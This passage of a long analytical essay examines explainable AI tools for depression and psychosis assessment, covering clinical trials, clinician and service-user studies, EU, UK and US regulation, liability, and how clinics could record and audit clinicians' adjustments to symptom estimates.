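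NHS Talking Therapies, which offers psychological treatment for depression and anxiety in England, has to decide quickly who needs guided self-help and who needs full therapy. Delgadillo and colleagues (*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, 2022) randomised clinicians to make this decision with or without a program that sorted patients into standard and complex cases. With the program, 52.3% of patients had a reliable and clinically significant improvement in depression, compared with 45.1% under the usual approach of starting most people on the less intensive treatment.

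This trial is some of the best evidence that a statistical tool can help in routine mental health care, and it is consistent with older comparisons between clinicians and formulas. Adjustable symptoms played no part in the benefit. Because the trial compared two ways of allocating treatment, the benefit may come from sending more people straight to intensive therapy, and the trial can't show whether clinicians gained anything from understanding the recommendation.

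Another tool in the same service, Limbic Access, is a chatbot that people use to refer themselves for treatment. Habicht and colleagues (2024) reported that referrals rose by 15% at services that used it and by 6% at similar services that didn't. Their study is about access to treatment and doesn't test whether clinicians assess people better once they arrive.

### What clinicians say they want to see

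Interviews and surveys cover what these evaluations leave out, because researchers can show people a chart and ask about it. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CHiRPE* with a model that predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. The model uses transcripts of a standard interview about 15 early symptoms, such as unusual ideas of guilt. Software divides each transcript by symptom, a language model summarises each part, and a smaller model classifies each summary. The majority classification is the final prediction.

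The model was correct about 91% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because about 84% of the 943 transcripts came from people at high risk. Dividing the interview by symptom improved accuracy more than summarising it did, so in this case the structure that made the result easier to explain also made it more accurate.

Fong and colleagues then asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate seven ways of explaining a prediction, from 1 to 5:

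| Explanation | Average rating for interpretability |
|---|---|
| Bars for individual words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with influential words coloured | 2.50 |
| Bars for symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written summary with a quotation | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| The most influential sentence for a symptom | 4.25 |
| Symptom bars with a written summary | 4.32 |

The clearest result is the 1.53-point jump from words to symptoms. Clinicians already ask about "ideas of guilt", while a word such as "always" means little by itself. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found that most of the 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff they interviewed preferred a chart of contributions to two other kinds of explanation. That looks like the opposite result, but their chart showed seven clinical measurements that the staff already knew how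 to read. In both studies, people seem to like contributions when they are shown in units they work with.

Symptom bars alone were rated lower than any written format. Adding a summary to the bars raised the rating by 0.61, while adding the bars to a summary raised it by only 0.24. One likely reason is that the text gives some of the evidence. A bar shows that guilt counted towards the result, while a quotation lets the clinician judge what the person said about guilt.

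thymia's system could offer this only in part. It could quote someone's answer to the mood question, but there is nothing to quote from a person reading Aesop aloud. If a sleep estimate comes from pitch and pauses, a written summary would have to describe the sound of the voice, and few clinicians would know how to check that against poor sleep.

The bars in CHiRPE also need careful reading because they don't add up to the final result. Each bar averages the contributions within a symptom, but the result is a majority vote, in which strong evidence about one symptom counts no more than weak evidence about another. Only two of the 20 written comments asked for a clearer account of the model's inputs and outputs.

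The ratings are a reasonable guide to layout but limited evidence about anything else, because clinicians had helped design the better-rated formats, the questionnaire took ten minutes, and no one had to make a decision about a patient. Fong and colleagues plan to test the system at 24 sites.

### Five psychologists and a treatment prediction

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues observed and questioned five psychologists as they used a treatment-prediction model. The psychologists belonged to the nine-person screening team of a Danish online clinic, and the model was built on data from that clinic's own patients. For each of four invented patients, the screen showed the probability of each treatment, how uncertain that probability was, and separate lists of the features for and against the prediction. The psychologists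 could look through the explanation but couldn't change an answer to see how that affected the prediction. Kelly and colleagues suggest adding "what-if" charts for this purpose.

Besides helping psychologists catch the model's mistakes, the explanations sometimes pointed to evidence that the psychologists had overlooked. One of the invented patients was afraid of bridges but had low scores on every questionnaire, so several psychologists were unsure what to recommend. The model predicted treatment for a specific phobia, and the list of features showed that this was because the patient had ticked a box saying that they had a phobia. One psychologist said, "Oh, didn't see that."

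The displays also caused some confusion. The psychologists mixed up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", although they could read both from the shape of the plots. One pointed out that a bar chart of questionnaire totals could mislead people because the questionnaires have different ranges. A moderate score on a long scale can make a taller bar than a severe score on a short one. Symptom contributions in log-odds avoid this problem because they share a scale, but few clinicians think in log-odds.

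All five psychologists wanted the model to use the free text in which applicants to the clinic describe their problems, which it never saw. One said that a case could look like clear depression on the scores but turn out, from the text, to be a clear rejection. The psychologists therefore had the kind of information that Meehl's critics say formulas lack, but they did not ask for a way to adjust the model to account for it.

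They were willing to let the tool send clear cases to an interview, but not to turn anyone away or make a diagnosis. They also wanted to know that it took suicide risk into account. These limits are sensible. They restrict what the tool may decide, and a clinic can enforce that restriction whether or not anyone reads the explanations.

Their trust had a weaker basis, which was that the model agreed with them. One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me". Another thought the model reasoned like a screener. This is to be expected, because its developers trained it to predict the treatments that the clinic's psychologists had chosen. If the team tends to miss a certain kind of patient, the model has probably learned to miss them too, and its agreement will then make the team more confident in the mistake. The psychologists had seen no figures on the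 model's accuracy, and several said they would need some before using it.

Four of the five interviewees already used AI chatbots in their private lives and came to the interview fairly optimistic. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a more sceptical team might have interpreted the same screens differently.

### What service users say

Norbury and colleagues surveyed 230 people who had a mental health diagnosis and had sought help from the NHS in the past year. They described a voice-based tool and asked how it compared with the usual questionnaires. About 71% were excited by the idea or somewhat interested, 19% were unsure and 10% were concerned. The respondents were volunteers from an online research platform, mostly white and comfortable with technology, and they were judging a tool they hadn't tried. People who avoid such platforms may well object most strongly to having their voices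 analysed.

The respondents mainly complained that questionnaires didn't let them add nuance or explain the context of an answer, and that filling them in felt like an impersonal tick-box exercise. This is the best argument from service users for something like the carer vignette, where the client explains the bad nights and the result changes. But a clinician using a paper questionnaire can also listen to that explanation. The client needs time to talk, and a tool helps only if it leaves more time for that.

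In their written comments, people most often asked for privacy and control over their recordings, evidence that the tool is accurate for different groups, and the backing of health professionals or public bodies. About 7% didn't want any AI-based screening. The survey results include no question about seeing symptom contributions or about a clinician changing them, so we don't know whether clients would want to be told that a symptom had been driving their result, or would want a say before the clinician removed it. Some might object to isolation, such as a carer who has finally told someone about not sleeping and then learns that it no longer counts towards the result.

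### When people like an explanation that doesn't help

Clinicians prefer explanations with written text. In the melanoma experiment, however, such text made wrong predictions more harmful for lay people, though not clearly for physicians. A high interpretability rating doesn't show whether a summary helps clinicians judge the evidence or is merely pleasant to read. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated wrong recommendations almost as helpful as correct ones.

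The preference for keeping control has the same weakness. Clinicians want to be able to override a score, and most of the comparisons since 1954 suggest that they do so too often. The hotline workers are a good counterexample, but we know this from records of what they did with wrong scores, which a survey of how they felt about the software would not have shown.

Ratings and interviews are still worth collecting because they can show that a chart is confusing, that a model lacks information everyone in the clinic relies on, or that people will refuse to use it. As the Vanderbilt trial illustrates, a display can't improve anything if nobody acts on it. But ratings and interviews are poor evidence of accuracy because the people answering usually don't know when the tool was wrong.

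Adjustable contributions could make this worse. The Danish psychologist trusted the model more each time it agreed, but that model produced its answers independently during the session. With an adjustable tool, a clinician can create the agreement by changing inputs, and may then take the new number as support for the original opinion. Showing the first probability next to the adjusted one would at least make it harder to forget where the agreement came from.

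## Who answers for the assessment

When a clinician isolates a client's sleep symptom, the resulting probability is partly the clinician's work. The developer still answers for the other 14 estimates and for how the software combines them. The clinic chose the tool and decides what happens to clients above a certain probability. A single figure such as "depression: 46%" does not show who did what. Visible contributions and a record of adjustments can show this, which would be useful even if they never made an assessment more accurate.

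Most of the relevant legal rules concern the tool's final output and the clinician's power to reject it, and few deal with changes to a single input.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these duties fall on the provider, here the company that develops the tool, and others on the deployer, here the clinic.

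*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and deployers can spot risks and monitor how the system works. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where they must identify the people who verified a match. It has no equivalent requirement to record which clinician isolated a symptom or why.

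The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what might affect its accuracy. Where relevant, they must also cover its explanation features and its performance for particular groups of people. A company that invites clinicians to change 15 symptom estimates should arguably report how accurate each one is, including for different groups. Norbury and colleagues did this only in part, by reporting an AUC for each symptom.

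The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" an output. None of this requires a way to change a single input, so a screen with "depression: 78%" and a reject button could meet the last requirement. Symptom contributions are more relevant to interpreting the output correctly, but they can also lead to misinterpretation, for example if a clinician mistakes a Shapley value for the effect of removing a symptom.

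*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, sets out the clinic's own duties. The clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a symptom tool, the most important support is probably time to check the estimates with the client. The clinic must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

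Article 26 also requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and this duty could apply to adjustments. The Act defines input data as data given to a system, or acquired by it, from which it produces an output. A sleep severity that a clinician types in seems to fit that definition. If so, a clinic may have to answer for careless adjustments as both bad data and bad clinical judgement.

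None of these four articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an old, unchanged tool without these duties, while a public hospital could do so only until the 2030 deadline.

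Research has paid little attention to compliance. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from 2013 to 2024. Only six dealt with legal or regulatory compliance, and seven included an audit for fairness or bias.

### Medical device law in Europe

A tool that estimates depression for clinicians will usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because of medical device law. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before the manufacturer can sell it. That requirement makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the Act's duties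 apply in addition to the device rules.

This arrangement may not last until 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). During the Omnibus negotiations, two committees of the European Parliament had also supported moving devices to a different part of the Act's Annex I, but the Omnibus moved only machinery. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* had objected that moving devices would let medical AI keep the "high-risk" label but lose the safeguards that give it meaning.

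The dispute has since shifted to the reform of device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws and asks the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Those rules would preserve part of what Article 26 requires of a clinic, but the details depend on upcoming negotiations.

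In Britain, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose and what its software does, according to *Digital mental health technology: qualification and classification*, 2025 guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A voice tool that calculates a probability of depression for a clinician would almost certainly qualify, because it has a medical purpose and does far more than store or display information. A company that sells similar software for general "wellbeing" has more room to argue that its product is not a medical device. British rules still put much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products, but the MHRA plans to move many of these products to higher classes. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, and the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* confirms that the proposed EU reforms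 would apply there.

### What the client can ask to know

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of how an AI system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a client would ask the clinic for it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus delay covers only Chapter III, which does not include Article 86. The right has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

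Probably no one can use Article 86 in practice yet. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems are in the postponed chapter. Annex III also doesn't list medical devices as such.

A voice tool might still be on the EU AI Act's high-risk list as an emotion recognition system, which the Act defines as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act's recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. An estimate of low mood from someone's voice looks like emotion recognition, while an estimate of low energy from the same recording may not. Lawyers could argue either way about depression, which is a disorder and not an emotion. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) have a section on emotion recognition. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the consultation on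 them ran until 23 July and that the draft creates no new obligations.

Clients may have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the AI Act's right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

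A decision can still fall under these rules when a clinician is involved. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (case C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a German agency whose credit scores banks used to decide on loans. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a condition probability could be an automated decision if a clinic nearly always follows it, even though a clinician signs the referral. A history of adjustments and overrides, with reasons, would be good evidence that the clinicians were really deciding, but an override button that nobody uses would not be.

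The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), bears directly on contributions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that it might be enough to say how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. A company that relies on trade secrets has to show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

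An adjustable tool can produce that kind of explanation. In the invented clinic, a client could learn that the tool returned 56% with a high sleep reading and would have returned 20% with a normal one. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. To do that, a client would also need to know that the clinician isolated sleep, because someone who learns only the final 46% can't object to the adjustment.

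### The FDA's test of whether a clinician can check

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

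The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. For the last one, it expects developers to describe the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and validation results in terms the clinician can follow. The revision is more lenient than the 2022 version in one respect. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because the software gives a single recommendation.

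A tool like thymia's almost certainly fails the first condition, because it analyses the sound and timing of recorded speech to draw a medical conclusion. A chart of contributions seems well suited to the fourth condition, but the software has to meet all four, so improving the display can't make the tool exempt. A program that combined typed questionnaire answers would have a better chance.

A speech tool also seems unlikely to meet the fourth condition. The symptom layer makes the result look easier to review than it is, because the clinician can check the sleep estimate by asking the client but can't review the pattern of pitch and pauses behind it.

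A speech tool would therefore normally need FDA authorisation. Portincasa and colleagues explain that the agency traditionally reviews a specific product and assumes it will stay the same. It now also accepts plans in which a manufacturer specifies updates in advance, so the model behind a chart can change without a new application each time. A tool sold in both the US and the EU must meet each one's requirements separately.

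### Illinois and other states

Illinois has a much stricter law for therapists. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supplementary support if they take full responsibility for it. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". They must review and approve any recommendations or treatment plans it produces. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

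The last ban has no exception for results that a professional reviews. A therapist in Illinois who used a voice tool to estimate low mood could break the law even if they checked and adjusted every estimate. The law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the ban would not cover a psychiatrist. It is less clear whether adding up a client's questionnaire answers with a statistical model counts as detecting a mental state.

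Other states have chosen lighter rules. Under Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from implying that an AI system's advice comes from a licensed health professional when it does not. Only the Texas law is very relevant to a chart of contributions, and a practitioner could meet its review requirement by reviewing the final record without opening the chart.

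### Who pays when the result is wrong

These laws mostly regulate how companies and clinics behave. A harmed client will want to know whom to sue. To win a negligence claim against a clinician, the client generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a competent professional and that this caused the harm.

Suppose the tool underestimates a client's low mood and returns a probability of 35%. The clinician accepts it and arranges no follow-up, and the client becomes seriously ill. Having relied on the tool won't give the clinician much legal protection, because any competent colleague would have asked about mood. The display may strengthen a claim against the clinician, since it showed a low estimate that one question could have corrected. If the clinic allowed no time for that question, it is exposed to a claim too.

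Now suppose the clinic follows up everyone above 50%, and the clinician isolates sleep because the client is a carer. In the invented clinic, this lowers the probability from 56% to 46%, so nobody follows up the client, who turns out to have depression. This time the clinician's change caused the missed follow-up. A court would look at whether the reason was good enough and what the clinician had asked before accepting it. If the probability had stayed above 50% after isolation, the clinic would still have followed up the client despite the same mistake.

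The developer might share the blame in the second case if the control did something the clinician had no reason to expect. For example, the result of isolating low energy depends on how the software treats that symptom's value. A clinician who presses "isolate" without knowing which rule the software uses has little control over the result.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against developers easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. The client has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Once the client has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence,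 and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a wrong estimate isn't necessarily a defect. People can expect less from a tool if its instructions include a warning that it misses two in five people with depression. An undocumented isolation rule or a badly miscalibrated symptom estimate would be a better basis for a claim. Under the Directive, a developer also can't pay the client less because someone else, such as the clinician, contributed to the harm. The developer can try to recover part of the money from the clinician afterwards, but the client doesn't have to wait for them to settle their shares.

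Portincasa and colleagues also mention an AI Liability Directive. That was only a proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025, so negligence claims against clinicians and clinics still depend on national law.

### How jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

McCradden and colleagues suggest that clinicians may fear being sued if they reject an AI's recommendation, and that this fear will grow if such tools become standard practice. Experiments with mock jurors partly support the fear.

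Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

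In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was used, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it. The pattern was similar in a second scenario about a missed cancer. Participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

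A clinician who isolates sleep and then misses depression is in a similar position to the radiologist in the 73% group. The software had flagged the client, and the record shows that the clinician switched off part of the evidence. Clinicians who expect to be judged this way have a reason to leave every estimate alone, including the wrong ones. The finding about error rates suggests a partial remedy, because jurors who knew how often a tool's positive results are wrong where depression is uncommon might judge a clinician's disagreement with the software differently.

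These experiments have limits. The participants read short descriptions of physical medicine and didn't hear evidence or deliberate for days. Courts in most European countries also decide such claims without a jury. No one seems to have tested how jurors react to a clinician who changes one input and gives a reason.

### The moral crumple zone

A more basic objection is that oversight may protect developers and institutions by shifting blame onto the clinician. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system's failure to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. That person can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to take over in a confusing situation.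 Public attention settled on the pilots' errors, although the design of the automation had helped put them in that situation.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and harder to hold its developers and buyers responsible. On this view, Article 14's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias achieves little, since even experienced clinicians follow wrong predictions.

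Adjustable contributions could make the problem worse. A clinician given a single probability makes one decision, to accept or reject it, but when there are 15 adjustable estimates, every error the clinician leaves in place can look like an omission. The developer can say that the clinician saw the estimate and could have changed it, even though the clinician had only a few minutes and no information about its reliability.

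One reply is that clinicians can have real control over a symptom's contribution. A pilot may have only seconds to understand a failing system, but a clinician can ask how someone has been sleeping and get an answer that the tool didn't have. The child welfare workers in Pennsylvania, who often resisted wrong risk scores, had that kind of independent information. This reply works well for sleep and appetite, but it is much weaker for errors that no conversation would reveal, such as a calibration curve that no longer fits after an adjustment or an undocumented rule for low energy.

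Another reply is that the law doesn't leave everything to the clinician. The provider has to document accuracy and build in oversight, and the clinic has to supply training and support. The Product Liability Directive also prevents a developer from using a clinician's mistake to reduce what it owes the client. These protections are sensible, but those in the AI Act won't apply to most medical devices before August 2028.

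Green proposes moving the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency should justify using it at all and show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. That evidence doesn't exist yet for symptom tools. Until it does, a clinic has weak grounds for telling its staff that the sliders make them responsible for the result.

A fairer division of responsibility would follow what each party can control. The clinician answers for the adjustments they make and for asking the questions any competent colleague would ask. The developer answers for the accuracy of the estimates and for what each control does. The clinic answers for choosing the tool, setting the threshold and giving people enough time. This division works only if someone can later reconstruct what happened.

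### A record of the sleep adjustment

A useful record of the carer's case would fit on half a page. The figures below come from the invented clinic.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clinician, time and model version | Dr A., 5 May, 10:14, version 3.2 |
| Original sleep estimate | High, contribution +0.40 |
| Original probability of depression | 56% |
| Kind of change | Sleep isolated |
| Reason and source | Up at night with an unwell dependent for the past week; slept normally before that; client's own account |
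| Recalculated probability | 46% |
| Decision | No referral; phone call in two weeks |
| Later outcome | Result of a diagnostic interview |

The kind of change matters because the same reason could lead to very different estimates. If the clinician had set sleep to "normal", the tool would have returned 20%, and someone reading only "sleep adjusted: carer" couldn't tell that this was a mistake. With the original estimate and the model version, an auditor can rerun the calculation and see what other changes would have produced.

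The model version is easy to leave out of the record. Developers update their models, and Lin found that even a technical change in how a model runs can alter its decisions. Without the version number, a clinic that finds a series of bad estimates can't tell whether the clients, the clinicians or the software changed.

The software should save the record when the clinician makes the adjustment. Royce Priem, commenting on the post *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* on Futurium, a European Commission forum, argues that nobody can reconstruct from later paperwork what a clinician saw or whether they could still intervene. For a symptom tool, those facts include which bars were on the screen and whether the clinician looked at them before or after meeting the client.

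The clinician's reason for a change is the hardest part of the record to trust. McCradden and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians tend to see an AI's explanations as a way to justify their decisions. A written reason can serve the same purpose, especially if the clinician picks it from a menu after reaching a conclusion. Asking for the source as well, such as the client, a relative or a sleep diary, at least shows whether anyone checked. The software should also separate trial slider movements from the change the clinician finally accepts, because some of the dermatologists who tested sliders were only exploring.

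The client's view belongs in the record too. McCradden and colleagues warn of testimonial injustice, which means giving a person's word less weight than it deserves. In one of their invented cases, a patient comes to an emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts, and staff send the patient back to their outpatient team because a model predicts low risk. An adjustment based on what the client says partly guards against this. But a clinician can also use the client's story against them, for example by isolating sleep when the client insists the bad nights began long before the caregiving. A line in the record for disagreement would keep that objection visible.

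Existing guidance supports most of these entries but doesn't require them. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and user changes. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, because an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight.

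A clinic would have to balance this against privacy. The reason in the example reveals something about the dependent, who never agreed to an assessment, and under the GDPR the client can ask for a copy of the record. "Caring for a relative at night" is enough, without the relative's name or illness. The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 26 of the EU AI Act may be too short, because a clinic could delete the adjustment before anyone knows the outcome. Copying the record into the client's health file, which clinics keep for years, would solve this.

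### What a service could learn from the records

One record helps to settle a complaint. Several hundred can show whether adjustments improve the probabilities.

Suppose clinicians isolate sleep for 200 clients like the carer, each time lowering the probability from 56% to 46%. Diagnostic interviews should find depression in about 92 of them if the adjusted figure was right, and in about 112 if the clinicians were discarding real evidence, however convincing their reasons. With about 200 clients, there would be an 80% chance of telling these two results apart. A clinic that assesses 1,000 people a year and isolates sleep for one in twenty would need four years to collect that many cases, and the developer would probably have updated the model by then. Clinics that use the same version would do better to pool their records.

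The service would have to interview a random sample of the clients below the threshold, and some whose estimates nobody adjusted. With a threshold of 50%, lowering an estimate to 46% removes the client from follow-up, so if the service interviewed only clients it follows up anyway, it would never discover its most serious mistakes. The interviews should take place within a week or two, since someone who is depressed six months later may not have been depressed at the first assessment.

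Other checks don't require interviews. The simplest is to count how often clinicians raise or lower the probability. If many adjusted results fall just below 50% and few just above it, someone is probably changing inputs to reach a decision they have already made. A service could also compare groups. For instance, clinicians might isolate poor sleep more often for women who care for relatives than for men with the same estimates, and those women could lose access to treatment as a result. These patterns don't prove an error, but a supervisor can use them to choose which cases to read.

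The records can also show when the tool is at fault. If clinicians at several clinics keep finding that clients with high estimates for sleep problems sleep well, and this started with version 3.2, the problem is the developer's, and individual clinicians should not have to keep correcting it. Under Article 26, a clinic with reason to think that a system presents a risk will have to inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The clinic could report how many estimates its clinicians had corrected.

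A service that uses the records mainly to discipline staff will soon get bad records, because clinicians will learn to write safe reasons or leave every estimate unchanged. The juror experiments suggest that they already have some cause to do so. A service would do better to review patterns across the team first, and to look at individual clinicians only when a pattern or a complaint points to them.
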